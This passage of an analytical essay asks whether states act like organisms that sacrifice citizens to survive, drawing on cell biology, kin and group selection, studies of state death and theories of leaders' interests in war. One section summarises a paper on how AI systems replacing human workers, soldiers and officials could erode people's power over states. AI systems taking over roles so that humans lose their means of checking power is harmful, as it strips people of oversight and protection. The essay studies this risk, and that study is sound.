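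Autonomy means that an organism's own needs partly determine which information matters to it. A state ignores most of the information it receives. Wendt points out that a state acts on even a real danger only after people have come to treat it as a matter of national security. American intelligence agencies knew about al-Qaeda for years before September 2001, but the government invaded Afghanistan only after the attacks. A forecaster therefore needs to know both what threatens a state and what its officials regard as a threat.

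States clearly lack the last feature, genetic reproduction. They copy each other's ministries, constitutions and armies, which Wendt compares to cloning. States have the other four features, with some reservations, but the missing one matters most for claim (c), because cells inherited their readiness to die from earlier generations of cells.

Wendt concludes that a state is not strictly an organism and proposes that it is a superorganism, a collection of separate creatures that work together like one organism. The usual examples are colonies of ants, termites and bees. Like citizens, bees do not die at once if their colony breaks up, and colonies do not pass on genes in the direct way that animals do. A colony also has no skin, and Wendt suggests that shared thought marks its boundary instead. Similarly, he suggests that a state's boundary consists of the people who take part in a common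 story about "us" and in the practices that keep the story going.

"Superorganism" fits states better than "organism" does. But most worker bees are sterile sisters and citizens are not, so a state could match the definition of a superorganism and still lack whatever makes a bee die for its hive.

### Why cells give themselves up

The developmental biologist Michael Levin gives the account of the body most favourable to the analogy in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019). He defines an agent by the size of the goals it can pursue, meaning how far away in space and time it can measure events and try to change them. A tick's goals barely extend beyond its own body, while a human can plan decades ahead.

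Cells in a body exchange electrical signals, partly through gap junctions, tiny channels between neighbouring cells. Together they can pursue goals that no single cell has, such as growing a leg to the right length. When experimenters put the facial organs of tadpoles in the wrong places, the eyes and jaws moved along unusual paths until the frog's face was largely normal, and then stopped. Because the organs took different paths to much the same result, this is good evidence that the body as a whole has a goal.

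States can do something similar. In 1941, the Soviet Union moved about 1,500 factories eastwards, away from the German advance, and restarted them. But a council in Moscow planned the evacuation, whereas no cell in a tadpole contains a plan of a face.

Levin argues that the cells of a body and bacteria are "equally selfish", but that the self body cells defend is larger. In cancer, that self shrinks. A cell that loses the signals from its neighbours reverts to behaving like its single-celled ancestors, multiplying, moving to wherever it can feed best, and treating the rest of the body as its surroundings. Its time horizon shrinks too. Healthy cells maintain a body for up to about a hundred years, far longer than many of them live, while a tumour may kill its host, and itself, within a year.

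Levin cites experiments to support this. Researchers made normal pigment cells in genetically normal tadpoles behave like spreading cancer by changing the voltage of a particular group of cells. The opposite change stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours. Communication between cells seems to have mattered at least as much as genes.

Citizens also communicate, and Spencer argued that language does in a society what nerve signals do in an animal. A garrison that has lost touch with its capital and begins to live off the villages it was guarding resembles a tumour. But the likeness is limited. Levin says that a part keeps a separate self only to the extent that it restricts information from its neighbours, and human beings restrict it a great deal. A soldier can hear the order to advance, understand why it matters, and still hide in a cellar because he wants to see his children again.

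#### Programmed cell death

The clearest example of sacrifice in the body is programmed cell death, or apoptosis. Enzymes inside the cell cut up its proteins and DNA, the cell shrinks and breaks into small pieces, and other cells eat them. The body uses it to remove cells that are old, damaged or surplus. In the thymus, where immune cells called T-cells mature, 95% of the developing cells die this way.

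According to *After cell death*, about 300 billion of the human body's roughly 37 trillion cells die each day, or nearly 1%. *There are only four basic modes of cell death* cites lower figures of 60 to 86 billion. France lost about 1.4 million soldiers in the First World War, around 3.5% of its population, in a little over four years. A human body loses that share of its cells in four or five days on the higher estimate and in about two to three weeks on the lower ones. It replaces them almost as fast, with cells that do the same work.

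Some mammalian cells seem to die unless other cells keep sending them signals to survive, whereas soldiers try to stay alive unless someone gives them a reason to risk death.

#### Hamilton's rule

Natural selection can favour a gene that makes its carrier die because relatives may carry copies of the same gene. The biologist William Hamilton stated the condition in the 1960s. A sacrifice is favoured when

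*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the reproduction that the individual gives up, *b* is the extra reproduction that others gain, and *r* is their relatedness. *The Meaning of Death* defines relatedness as the genetic similarity of two individuals compared with the average similarity of everyone who interacts. Within a clone, *r* is 1. The cells of a body come very close to this, because they all descend from one fertilised egg and differ only by later mutations. *Multicellularity in animals* explains that the interests of members of a clone coincide perfectly, since anything that increases the group's reproduction also spreads each member's genes.

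Suppose that one death saves ten lives, and count each life as one unit of reproduction:

| Who is saved | Relatedness | Lives that one death must save | Value of saving ten | Does selection favour it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells of the same body | 1 | More than 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Full siblings | 0.5 | More than 2 | 5 | Yes |
| First cousins | 0.125 | More than 8 | 1.25 | Just |
| Second cousins | 0.031 | More than 32 | 0.31 | No |
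| Fellow citizens, compared with foreigners | 0.01 (assumed) | More than 100 | 0.1 | No |
| Fellow citizens, compared with each other | 0 | No number is enough | 0 | No |

The last row follows from the definition of relatedness. Two people picked at random from a country where everyone mixes freely are exactly as similar as the average pair, so their relatedness is zero. They may be slightly more alike than a citizen and a foreigner, which the assumed figure of 0.01 illustrates. Even at 0.01, a sacrifice with ten times the benefit needed to favour it in a cell would have only a tenth of the benefit needed to favour it in a citizen.

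People do die for strangers, and biologists disagree about how much the rule explains. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, its most general form is so abstract that it covers every case of natural selection, even those where relatedness is zero. But kinship cannot explain why a conscript from one end of a country dies for people at the other end. Training, law, belief and social pressure can, and a government may lose its influence over any of them within months.

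A defender of the analogy could reply that the parts of an organism need not be related. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* describes the events in which independent creatures became parts of a larger individual. Animal bodies and insect colonies evolved from groups of relatives, but the complex cell arose when one single-celled organism took in an unrelated one. The engulfed organism's descendants are mitochondria, which now supply most of our cells' energy.

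Mitochondria cannot live or reproduce outside their cell, so they share its fate. Citizens come closest to this when an enemy intends to kill them even if they surrender. They may then fight with a unity that looks like a hive's. But in that case fighting is also each citizen's best hope of survival, so their unity would not show that the state had put itself above them.

### What group selection needs

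Wendt recognises that superorganisms require group selection, in which natural selection favours some groups over others. For a long time most biologists thought this almost impossible. If a few members of a group sacrifice themselves and the rest do not, the selfish members leave more offspring, until eventually only they remain. David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober helped to revive the idea by arguing that a group with many self-sacrificing members may grow fast enough to outweigh the disadvantage those members have within it.

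Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. Each selfish person leaves one descendant plus a bonus equal to the share of the group willing to make sacrifices for its defence, which benefits everyone. Each willing person leaves 0.1 fewer descendants than a selfish person in the same group, because some willing people die young.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing members at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
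| Willing members a generation later | 136 of 172 (79.1%) | 22 of 118 (18.6%) | 158 of 290 (54.5%) |

The willing share falls inside both groups but rises overall, because Group A grows much faster. If the groups simply carry on, this rise cannot last, because the willing share keeps shrinking in each group until it approaches zero. For willingness to survive, offshoots of groups like A have to replace selfish groups faster than selfishness spreads within each group.

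A group is more likely to act as a single agent if it suppresses competition among its members. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* describes how bodies do this. As a clump of cells grows, selfish cells may appear that reproduce at the group's expense. The conflict is reduced when some cells reproduce and the others do the rest of the work, because most cells then have no descendants of their own to compete for. Sterile worker bees are in a similar position. States limit competition by punishing theft and murder, but their citizens still compete for money, promotion and office, and nearly all of them can have children.

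Group selection also requires losing groups to die often. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of warfare among small societies in New Guinea to estimate that between about 2% and 31% of local groups died out in each generation. They concluded that even at those rates, a single custom that helped the group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by group selection. Modern states die far less often, and conquest has ended very few since 1945. Defeated populations also tend to survive. Germany and Japan were totally defeated in 1945, and by the late 1960s they had two of the world's largest economies.

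Successful practices can spread between states without any state dying. Japan, for example, remodelled its army along German lines in the 1880s without being conquered by Germany. But rulers choose what to copy, and a ruler may be more willing to copy another state's secret police than its custom of leaders resigning after a failure.

Wendt nevertheless writes that group selection among states "seems indisputable". His evidence is that states enforce laws and care for the sick, and that young men and women die in large numbers in war. This shows that states restrain their members and that members make sacrifices, but not that states whose members sacrifice more have replaced states whose members sacrifice less, as selection between states would require.

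#### Thayer and the critics

Wendt cites the political scientist Bradley Thayer as one of the realists who have brought evolution into the study of war. In *Bringing in Darwin* (2000), Thayer tried to give realism a scientific foundation. Earlier realists had explained the pursuit of power by human wickedness or a lust to dominate, neither of which was easy to test. Thayer argued that natural selection would have made humans inclined to be egoistic and seek dominance, so realists could explain these traits without theology or metaphysics. Duncan Bell and Paul MacDonald replied in 2001 that the sociobiology Thayer relied on, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution, was too contested to provide that foundation.

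It also doesn't follow that selfish genes produce selfish people. Hamilton's rule assumes that genes spread only by making more copies of themselves, but it predicts great generosity among close relatives.

Even if Thayer is right, the argument doesn't support claim (c), because it places the drive for power in individuals. If leaders are ambitious by nature, their ambition may explain an aggressive foreign policy without the state having a drive of its own.

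### What holds a state together instead

Citizens differ from cells in at least two ways that matter in a war. They can leave. More than five million Ukrainians took refuge abroad after Russia invaded in February 2022, though the Ukrainian government barred most men between 18 and 60 from leaving. Citizens can also have other loyalties. In early 1992, hundreds of thousands of former Soviet soldiers stationed in Ukraine swore allegiance to the new Ukrainian state.

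Citizens can also outlive their state, and unlike cells, they can decide to redesign it or join another. In March 1990, East Germans gave the most votes to an alliance that promised rapid unification with West Germany. By October their state no longer existed, and its roughly 16 million people were citizens of another one.

States therefore have to create the unity that cells get from common descent and constant signalling. Pomona College's *Liberty of Subjects*, a set of teaching notes on Hobbes, shows the difficulty by ranking the possible results of a battle for one soldier. From best to worst, they are running away while the others fight, fighting alongside them, running when everybody runs, and fighting while the rest run. Whatever the others do, he is better off running, so if every soldier reasons this way, the army falls apart.

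| Institution | How it changes the choice | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conscription | Takes away the option of staying at home | People hide, emigrate or buy exemptions |
| Pay and pensions | Makes service worth more than other work | The money runs out or loses its value |
| Punishment | Makes running more dangerous than staying | Too many run for the state to catch them |
| Nationalism | Makes soldiers care about people they have never met | The feeling attaches to a region, a faith or a rival government |

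Suppose that one in ten soldiers who stay will die, and that the army catches and shoots one deserter in five. Running is then twice as dangerous as staying. If so many run that the army can catch only one in fifty, running becomes five times safer than staying, and more soldiers will run. An army that depends on punishment may therefore look solid until shortly before it collapses. Nationalism is more robust because soldiers who care about the outcome have a reason to stay when nobody is watching, though it takes years of schooling and shared experience to build.

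A post on the blog Overcoming Bias suggests that governments run schools, medicine and pensions partly because people feel attached to whoever provides such services, and that attachment is useful in war. The post offers little evidence for this. One reader replied that few people in Germany and Italy, which both have extensive welfare states, say they would fight for their country.

All these institutions work through people who know what the state is asking of them and can compare it with what they want. This is the main difference from cell signalling, and it makes the sacrifice a state can obtain vary much more than a body's. How much a state can obtain depends on the cause, the odds, the government's reputation and how the last war went.

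### Predictions that survive

The analogy is still useful for a few predictions. A state will probably keep its borders, routines and most of its policies while the people in it change, as a body keeps its form while its cells change. When its leaders feel threatened, they are likely to restrict competition and exit by extending conscription, closing borders and punishing dissent. Observers can look for these measures but should be careful about treating them as signs of unity, because a government that has to stop its citizens from leaving has less reason to believe that they share its goals.

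Levin's account of cancer also suggests how states break down. Tumours called teratomas can contain well-formed teeth, hair or muscle without forming a body, which shows that cells can stay organised at a level between the single cell and the whole. If signals, pay and punishment fail in a state, soldiers may likewise organise themselves by regiment, province or clan. Early signs would include unpaid units raising their own money and local commanders negotiating their own truces. Because this is only a comparison, it suggests what to look for but not how likely a breakdown is.

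A state cannot be expected to sacrifice its citizens as a body sacrifices its cells. The body's cells are nearly identical genetically, mostly leave no descendants of their own, and cannot live elsewhere, whereas citizens are mostly unrelated, have families, and can often leave or surrender. A state may still demand enormous sacrifices, and sometimes get them, but explaining each case requires looking at its institutions, its leaders and what its people want.

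Biology gives even less support to claim (d), that a state will accept catastrophic risk to preserve itself. The body readily uses up cells that it can replace within days, such as those of the skin and blood, but not its neurons and heart muscle cells, most of which it cannot replace. A bee colony loses workers defending the hive but keeps its queen inside. A state that behaved like either might accept heavy losses at the front, but it would try hard to avoid a war that could destroy its cities, its farmland and most of the people who know how to run them.

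## Separating the survival of the state from the survival of its people

Claim (d), that a state will accept catastrophic risk to preserve itself, depends on what the state is trying to preserve. Many scholars of international relations say that states seek survival above all, but few say what has to survive. It could be the territory, the independent government, the rulers or the people.

### Waltz's assumption and its exceptions

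The best-known version of the assumption that states seek survival is in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states may want anything from conquering the world to being left alone, but one that no longer exists can pursue none of these aims. He wrote that "the survival motive is taken as the ground of action" in a world where no state is sure of its security. He meant this as a simplification, like economists' assumption that firms seek profit, not as a description of what motivates officials every day.

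Waltz also allowed that no state acts only to survive, and that some persistently value other goals more, for instance when they would rather merge with another state than remain separate. Even without these exceptions, survival in his argument is a means to other ends, so it need not take priority over all of them. For example, parents have to be alive to bring up their children, yet some would die to save them.

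*Making sense of survival* (Kadercan 2013) argues that neorealists have also used several meanings of survival as if they were one. John Mearsheimer, for example, uses the word to mean that a state keeps its territory and runs its own domestic politics. Other realists write about security, which one widely accepted definition describes as the probability that nobody will challenge a state's core interests over a reasonable period. Kadercan objects that almost anything can be a core interest and that the definition does not specify what "reasonable" means.

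The same event can count as survival under one of these meanings and not under another. In March 1918, the Bolsheviks signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk with Germany and its allies. Russia kept its independence but lost a huge amount of territory, which held about a third of the old empire's population. Lenin, who had threatened to resign unless his colleagues accepted the terms, was mainly trying to save the revolution.

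Kadercan asks what a state stands to lose if it fails to look after itself, and how fear of that loss affects what it does. He answers that governing elites worry about the stability of the regime and the territorial integrity of the state. An enemy who wants a province threatens the state's territory, and an enemy who wants new rulers threatens the regime, so the same government may bargain with the first and fight the second to the end. This makes the assumption easier to test, but it also attributes the fear to a fairly small group of people rather than to the state. Kadercan says he is not replacing neorealism with a theory of leaders' private gains, but his account may be hard to tell apart from one in practice, because leaders whose regime falls usually lose a good deal themselves.

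### How often states die

Tanisha Fazal, an American political scientist, was the first to study the death of states systematically. She defines a state's death as its formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. According to Linda Kinstler's Hebrew essay *איך מדינות מתות* (2026), 66 of the 207 states in Fazal's count had died by 2000, most of them violently. The count leaves out Indigenous nations, and Fazal writes that including them would show far more deaths in North America and Australia.

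Nearly half the states that existed in 1816 no longer do, but Fazal (2004) finds in *State Death in the International System* that conquest and occupation virtually stopped ending states after 1945. North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 is a probable exception, according to *what's the difference?* (2022), a blog's repost of a news article. Since 1945, voluntary mergers and break-ups have ended far more states than violence has.

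Fazal (2008), in *State Death*, attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest that the United States backed with its power, and warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. By March 2025 she thought the norm was crumbling. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), excerpted on RealClearWorld, she describes Russia's attempt to capture all of Ukraine as an outlier, but expects other powers to be more tempted by conquest if Russia keeps part of the country with international recognition.

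Fazal also found that the relationship between a state's power and its survival was tenuous. Location mattered more, and buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and gain from it, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, which is known as a commitment problem.

#### Lemke's wider count

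The political scientist Douglas Lemke thinks that studies like Fazal's leave out most of the relevant cases, because they count only states that others recognise. *Territorial Contenders* (Lemke and Crabtree 2019) identifies 187 organisations, including the Islamic State, that governed people and territory inside 62 recognised states but lacked general diplomatic recognition. On average they had about 1.5 million residents and access to about 9,000 troops, and about 80% of them experienced conflict. The data cover an average of roughly ten years per organisation, so these organisations die much more often than recognised states do.

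Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, counts both kinds as states and finds that stronger states do not die less often and that states that win their conflicts do not live longer. Gleditsch, reviewing the book, notes that defeat does raise the risk of death. The two findings are compatible if a state that fights and wins is no safer than one that stays out. In that case, a state that cared only about lasting as long as possible would have little reason to seek out wars, even ones it expected to win.

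The wider count supports Fazal on geography but complicates her account of the norm against conquest. Lemke's chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) finds that buffer states again die more often, partly because they are more likely to lose wars. But another chapter, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), finds that in the developing world only the unrecognised contenders became less likely to die after 1945, although the norm is supposed to protect recognised states. Lemke attributes the disagreement to his sample, since Fazal's result disappears when he leaves out the developed world. One possible reason is that few countries in Africa and Asia were independent before 1945, so there were few earlier deaths to compare with later ones.

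In *State-Making Lessons For International Relations Research*, Lemke also treats a revolution that replaces a country's basic institutions as the death of one state and the birth of another, so that Cuba has had two states since the early twentieth century. By this standard, the Iranian state died in 1979. Gleditsch says it may be reasonable to count a replaced government as a dead state, but asks where this would stop, since a coup or a change of regime by people who held no territory might then count too. Forecasts are clearer if they treat revolution and the loss of a province separately, because rulers may resist one much harder than the other.

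#### What rare death does to selection

Waltz did not need every state to want to survive, because he expected competition to harm reckless states and benefit those that act rationally, as Mann summarises in *Explaining the Irrationality of War*. Waltz compared this to a market that drives badly run firms out of business.

But like group selection, this works only if failure is common, and Waltz saw that states rarely fail. In 1979 he wrote that he would bet on states, "perhaps even on Uganda", to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM over the next century. His list of states included the Soviet Union, which broke up twelve years later, though not because a rival conquered it.

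Selection among states would work slowly. Suppose half of all states are careful and half are reckless, and that each year one in 400 careful states and one in 200 reckless states die, which is roughly in line with the loss of nearly half the states that existed in 1816. After a century, careful states would make up about 56% of the survivors. If the rates were one in 10,000 and one in 5,000, which is closer to the risk of conquest since 1945, the careful share would reach only 50.25% over the same period.

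New states also form much faster than old ones disappear. In *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, Cederman, Girardin and colleagues discuss the sociologist Charles Tilly's formula that "war made the state and the state made war", which implies that wars leave ever larger and more powerful states. Europe fitted this pattern for a while, going from about sixty states in 1816 to about twenty by 1914. But in the twentieth century empires broke up and the average size of a state halved. The United Nations has grown from 51 founding members to 193. Many of the newcomers inherited their borders from colonial powers and did not have to defeat a neighbour to exist.

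Weak states usually survive, so the rarity of state death is poor evidence that selection has made states good at avoiding it. Somalia, for example, had no effective central government for years after 1991 but kept its seat at the United Nations. If selection acts on states at all, it seems to eliminate those in bad locations more than those that lack determination. The argument that a state will fight to the end because those unwilling to do so have died out is therefore weak, and any such determination must have another source.

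### States that chose to die

In *When States Choose to Die* (2003), Dustin Howes takes up Waltz's exception and questions the assumption that states want to survive. He also traces the emphasis on regime survival back to Machiavelli. East Germany ended after its voters backed parties promising unification, and several other states have also given up their existence without being conquered.

In 1992, the Czech and Slovak prime ministers, Václav Klaus and Vladimír Mečiar, negotiated the end of Czechoslovakia. Polls showed that most people in both halves opposed it, but there was no referendum. In November, the federal parliament voted to dissolve the state and, with it, the parliament. The state ended peacefully at midnight on 31 December, leaving some 15 million people living in two new countries. The split ended the state against the wishes of most citizens, but it gave each prime minister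 a country to run after the two could not agree on a common government.

Syria merged with Egypt in 1958. Syrian officers and politicians had asked Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, for a union because they feared a communist takeover and each other. Syrian army officers ended the union in 1961. North and South Yemen united in 1990, and the leader of the south became vice-president of the new state. Four years later, he and other southern leaders declared the south independent again, and the north defeated them in a war of about two months. The southern leaders accepted the loss of their state while they had a share of power in the new one, which fits Kadercan's emphasis on elites better than the idea that the state itself has a drive to survive.

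The Soviet Union is harder to classify. In March 1991, about three-quarters of voters in a referendum chose to preserve it, although six of the fifteen republics refused to take part. In August, senior officials tried to save it by a coup, which collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not attack the crowd outside the Russian parliament. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of December, and hardly anyone had used its army, one of the largest in the world, to preserve it.

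These cases show that not every state puts its existence above everything else, but they are weaker evidence of how a state behaves under attack. In each case, most people expected to keep their homes and many politicians expected to keep a career, which nobody can assume in a conquest.

The table separates what ended from what survived.

| Case | State | Regime | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1990 | Ended | Ended | Lived on as citizens of a united Germany |
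| Iran, 1979 | Survived | Ended | Lived on under new rulers |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | Survived | Fell to a Vietnamese invasion in 1979 | About a fifth to a quarter died under the Khmer Rouge |
| Carthage, 146 BC | Ended | Ended | The Romans killed or enslaved the people of the city |

A leader who warns that "we will cease to exist" might mean any of the four. Citizens are likely to think of mass killing and enslavement, as at Carthage, even when the leader faces something closer to the overthrow of a regime, as in Iran in 1979.

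### Whether "existential threat" means anything

Sergey Kucherenko, a philosopher at HSE University in Moscow, would drop the phrase "existential threat" when the subject is a state. In *Existential Threat as a Casus Belli* (2023), he argues that a state's death differs from a person's, which is permanent. A state can survive the complete turnover of its population, which can happen within about 150 years, and the loss of much of its territory. Only the loss of sovereignty, meaning supreme authority, seems to kill it, and even that is often temporary. Thirty of the fifty dead states on Fazal's 2004 list exist again, including some, such as Poland, that fell to Nazi Germany and reappeared after the Allied victory.

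Kucherenko concludes that a state is a set of norms that people try to put into practice, or a project that some group pursues. Its death can therefore be reversed, a little like that of Sherlock Holmes, whom Arthur Conan Doyle killed off and later brought back. Different groups in a country also have different projects. Kucherenko thinks that Nouri al-Maliki's Shia government in Iraq would have denied that the American invasion of 2003 cost the country its sovereignty, because it believed Saddam Hussein had already taken sovereignty from the people. If "existential threat" is taken literally, a ruling party could also apply the term to an election defeat, which is worrying when Russia's nuclear doctrine refers to the very existence of the state. Kucherenko recommends asking instead what each group stands to gain or lose.

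That is a useful habit for anyone reading a speech by a threatened government. *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age* raises a related question about whose survival is at stake when people talk about nuclear weapons. But Kucherenko's conclusion that the phrase is meaningless goes too far. Some cases are borderline, but others are clear, and nobody in Warsaw in 1940 could reasonably have doubted that Poland had lost its independence. The death of a state also does harm even if the state is later revived. After the partition of 1795, Poles waited 123 years for a state of their own, so hardly anyone who saw it disappear lived to see it return.

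The stronger reply is that conquest can threaten a people's existence, even if philosophers never agree on what it does to the state. About six million Polish citizens, roughly one in six and around half of them Jews, died under occupation before Poland reappeared in 1945. Kucherenko writes that this Poland was much the same as the Poland of the 1930s, which may be true of the state but not of its people. Lemke's account of how the United States grew includes war and genocide against Native Americans, whose nations Fazal's count leaves out.

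The reply also separates claims that Kucherenko treats alike. He notes that Ukraine and Russia both say they are averting an existential threat. Ukraine says it faces a genocidal conquest, and Russia says that Ukraine's admission to NATO would endanger Russia's security and even its sovereignty. Observers can partly check the Ukrainian claim by looking at what Russian forces do in places they control. In Bucha, near Kyiv, investigators found the bodies of hundreds of civilians after Russian forces withdrew in 2022. The Russian claim depends on predictions about what NATO might do if Ukraine joined.

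Most conquerors since 1816 have not tried to destroy the population, so a threat to the state is only sometimes a threat to the people. What the enemy has done to people it already rules, and whether civilians who could flee are doing so, can help show whether the people are also in danger.

### Why states serve their citizens at all

A state can outlive a large share of its people, yet most states build schools and hospitals for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI might slowly reduce human influence, argues that states treat people fairly well mainly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys without being forced. The paper cites Tilly's argument that this reliance pushed states towards more responsive institutions. A government that wanted a motivated army and an educated workforce had reason to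 extend political rights and schooling.

Elections are the most visible way citizens control a state, but Kulveit and colleagues think the state's dependence on its citizens may matter even more. This dependence also constrains dictatorships, because even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders, as some Soviet soldiers did in August 1991. But the need for soldiers has not always been good for citizens. It gave conscripts some bargaining power, but it also led states to send millions of them to the front in 1914.

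Lemke's work on state-making modestly supports the argument. He scores 181 states in 2006 on two scales: capacity, a state's ability to govern and raise resources, and legitimacy, how far its people accept it as appropriate. Most states score about equally on both. Russia, Belarus, Libya and Syria had noticeably more capacity than legitimacy and relied on coercion. By the end of 2011, Libya's regime had fallen and Syria was sliding into civil war. Russia and Belarus have held together in the twenty years since 2006, so a state can evidently last a long time without much consent.

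#### States that need their people less

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states, which live largely on outside income such as oil revenue, to show what happens when a state depends less on its citizens. These states tax their citizens little, so citizens take less part in politics, and the rulers can use the outside income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

The example is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Kuwait taxes its citizens little and gives them free health care and, very often, government jobs, while foreign workers with far fewer rights do most of the labour. A state that doesn't need its citizens may still look after them out of habit, national feeling or a wish to avoid unrest, but citizens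 who depend on that generosity have less power to demand that it continue.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could further weaken states' dependence on their people. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from them. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the need for police and soldiers who might disobey, and AI-written laws could become too complicated for people to use in their own defence. Competition would push governments to replace people in these roles, because states that kept them might fall behind rivals that did not. In the extreme case, states would pursue their own survival and power while "viewing humans as potential threats or inconveniences". Kulveit and colleagues accept that states have always had some incentive to preserve themselves, but think that their need for people kept it in check.

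This would bring claims (b) and (c) closer to the truth than they have ever been. A body protects the cells it cannot replace, and a state has a similar reason to avoid a war that would kill its engineers, doctors and farmers. If machines could do their work, that reason would weaken. But the state would depend on data centres, chip factories and power stations, which are few, expensive and easy to find from the air, so it might become more willing to risk its people without becoming more willing to risk a major war.

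Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the idea that states look after people only because they need them. Most pensioners no longer work or fight, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost anyone else. Pensioners vote, and many people think they have earned the money. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes protect people only while officials, judges and soldiers are willing to enforce election results, and that AI might take over those jobs. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether laws and elections could last if the people they protect had no other power over the state, which no country has yet tested.

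The paper suggests ways to measure whether a state is moving that way, including AI's share of the economy and its role in courts, policy-making and the security forces. Its role in the security forces is probably the most useful to watch in a conflict, because a government whose soldiers can no longer refuse an order has lost one of the main reasons to care whether the public supports the war.

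## Checking whether the leader's interest explains the choice

Kadercan's point that governing elites fear for their regime suggests a simpler explanation of why states fight on despite terrible losses. The ruler may be trying to keep office or stay alive, which could be mistaken for the state's will to survive. Rosa states this view in *The Industry of States and the Society of Nations*: "The state is a firm, it is not a person". On this account, a state's managers make its decisions and pursue their own goals as far as the citizens let them.

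### Whose support a ruler needs

Selectorate theory, developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare define the selectorate as everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the part of the selectorate whose support the leader cannot do without. The winning coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few thousand officers and officials in a dictatorship.

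Leaders can reward supporters privately, with money, jobs and licences, or publicly, with things that benefit everybody, such as good roads or victory in a war. A ruler with $1 billion to spend could give $1 million to each member of a coalition of 1,000, which buys a lot of loyalty. The same money would give 10 million voters only $100 each, so a ruler who relies on them does better to spend it on something they can all use.

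In 1999, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues applied this reasoning to war. Leaders who depend on a large coalition cannot make up for a defeat with private favours, so they put more resources into wars and avoid those they may lose. A leader with a small coalition can lose and still reward the thousand people whose support matters. Saddam Hussein lost Kuwait in 1991 and ruled Iraq for twelve more years. In later statistical tests, the odds of victory made little difference to whether small-coalition leaders went to war.

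The theory is about resources, but it also has an implication for lives. Losing conscripts from villages outside the coalition does little to threaten a dictator's hold on power, but losing the units that guard the capital is far more dangerous to him. A state may therefore risk some citizens' lives freely and protect others, as claim (c) would predict, without ranking any whole above its parts. But once a war has started, a democratic leader who needs to win may send more soldiers to their deaths than a dictator who can stay in power after a defeat, so the theory doesn't imply that dictators always waste lives and democrats save them.

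Rosa adds that rulers' aims depend on whether they own the state or manage it. Managers who cannot keep the proceeds tend to want a bigger state, much as executives may prefer sales to profits. A monarch who regards the country as family property has a reason to look after it. Henry VII of England and Louis XI of France, for example, looked for the cheapest ways to keep rivals from attacking.

Scholars also disagree about which leaders lose office after a defeat. Sarah Croco and Jessica Weeks argue in *War outcomes and leader tenure* that earlier studies overlooked whether people hold the leader responsible for entering the war and whether the country's institutions make it possible to remove a leader. A prime minister who inherits a war may be more likely to stay in office after losing it than one who started it.

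### Leaders who cannot afford peace

Goemans (2000) asks in *War and Punishment* why losing sides often fight on. He first treats each state as a unitary actor with a minimum settlement it will accept. Suppose two states are fighting over 100 villages and each insists on at least 60. After a battle, the loser reduces its demand to 45, but the winner raises its own to 75. They now agree more closely on who is winning, but their demands still total 120 villages. They can make peace only if the loser comes down to 25, so it has to lower its demand by more than the winner raises its own.

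Some governments refuse to do this, and Goemans thinks they refuse because of what would happen to their leaders at home. He distinguishes three types of regime. A dictatorship can usually repress its opponents after a small defeat, so its leader has most to fear from a disastrous one. Democratic leaders may lose office, but they can usually expect a peaceful retirement. A mixed regime shuts a large part of the population out of power but can't fully repress it.

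Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, recorded whether leaders of each regime type stayed in power after wars, lost it, or lost it and also suffered exile, prison or death. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to be punished in this last way after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one. Such leaders have no reason to settle for a moderate defeat, and wars that a mixed regime was losing did last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides.

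Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. If a settlement is certain to ruin a leader, and fighting on offers a 20% chance of victory and so of escaping ruin, the leader can only gain by fighting on. This is true whether the extra fighting kills a thousand people or a million, provided that the leader doesn't care about them and the army keeps obeying.

The table compares this leader with two others. The scores are invented but follow Goemans's pattern, with staying in office worth 100 to each leader and execution worth 0. The last column gives the chance of victory at which fighting on becomes the better choice.

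| Leader of a | After a moderate defeat | After a disastrous defeat | Fighting on with a 20% chance of victory | Chance of victory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 80 | 55 | 64 | 56% |
| Dictatorship | 90 | 10 | 28 | 89% |
| Mixed regime | 5 | 0 | 20 | 5% |

The democrat and the dictator settle, and the leader of the mixed regime fights on. The result depends mainly on how much worse a disaster would be for the leader than a moderate defeat. If voters punished small defeats as harshly as large ones, so that the democrat scored 55 for both, the democrat would gamble too. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse this as a problem between citizens and a leader who knows more than they do. Threatening to punish leaders for losing may deter reckless wars, but it also makes the wars that do start harder to stop.

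War destroys so much that a country would often be better off offering its ruler a comfortable exile and a pension to stop fighting. But a later government could have the ruler arrested, so the country faces a commitment problem like those between states. Critics of the International Criminal Court's 2011 arrest warrant for Muammar Gaddafi similarly warned that the threat of arrest would make him hold on to power.

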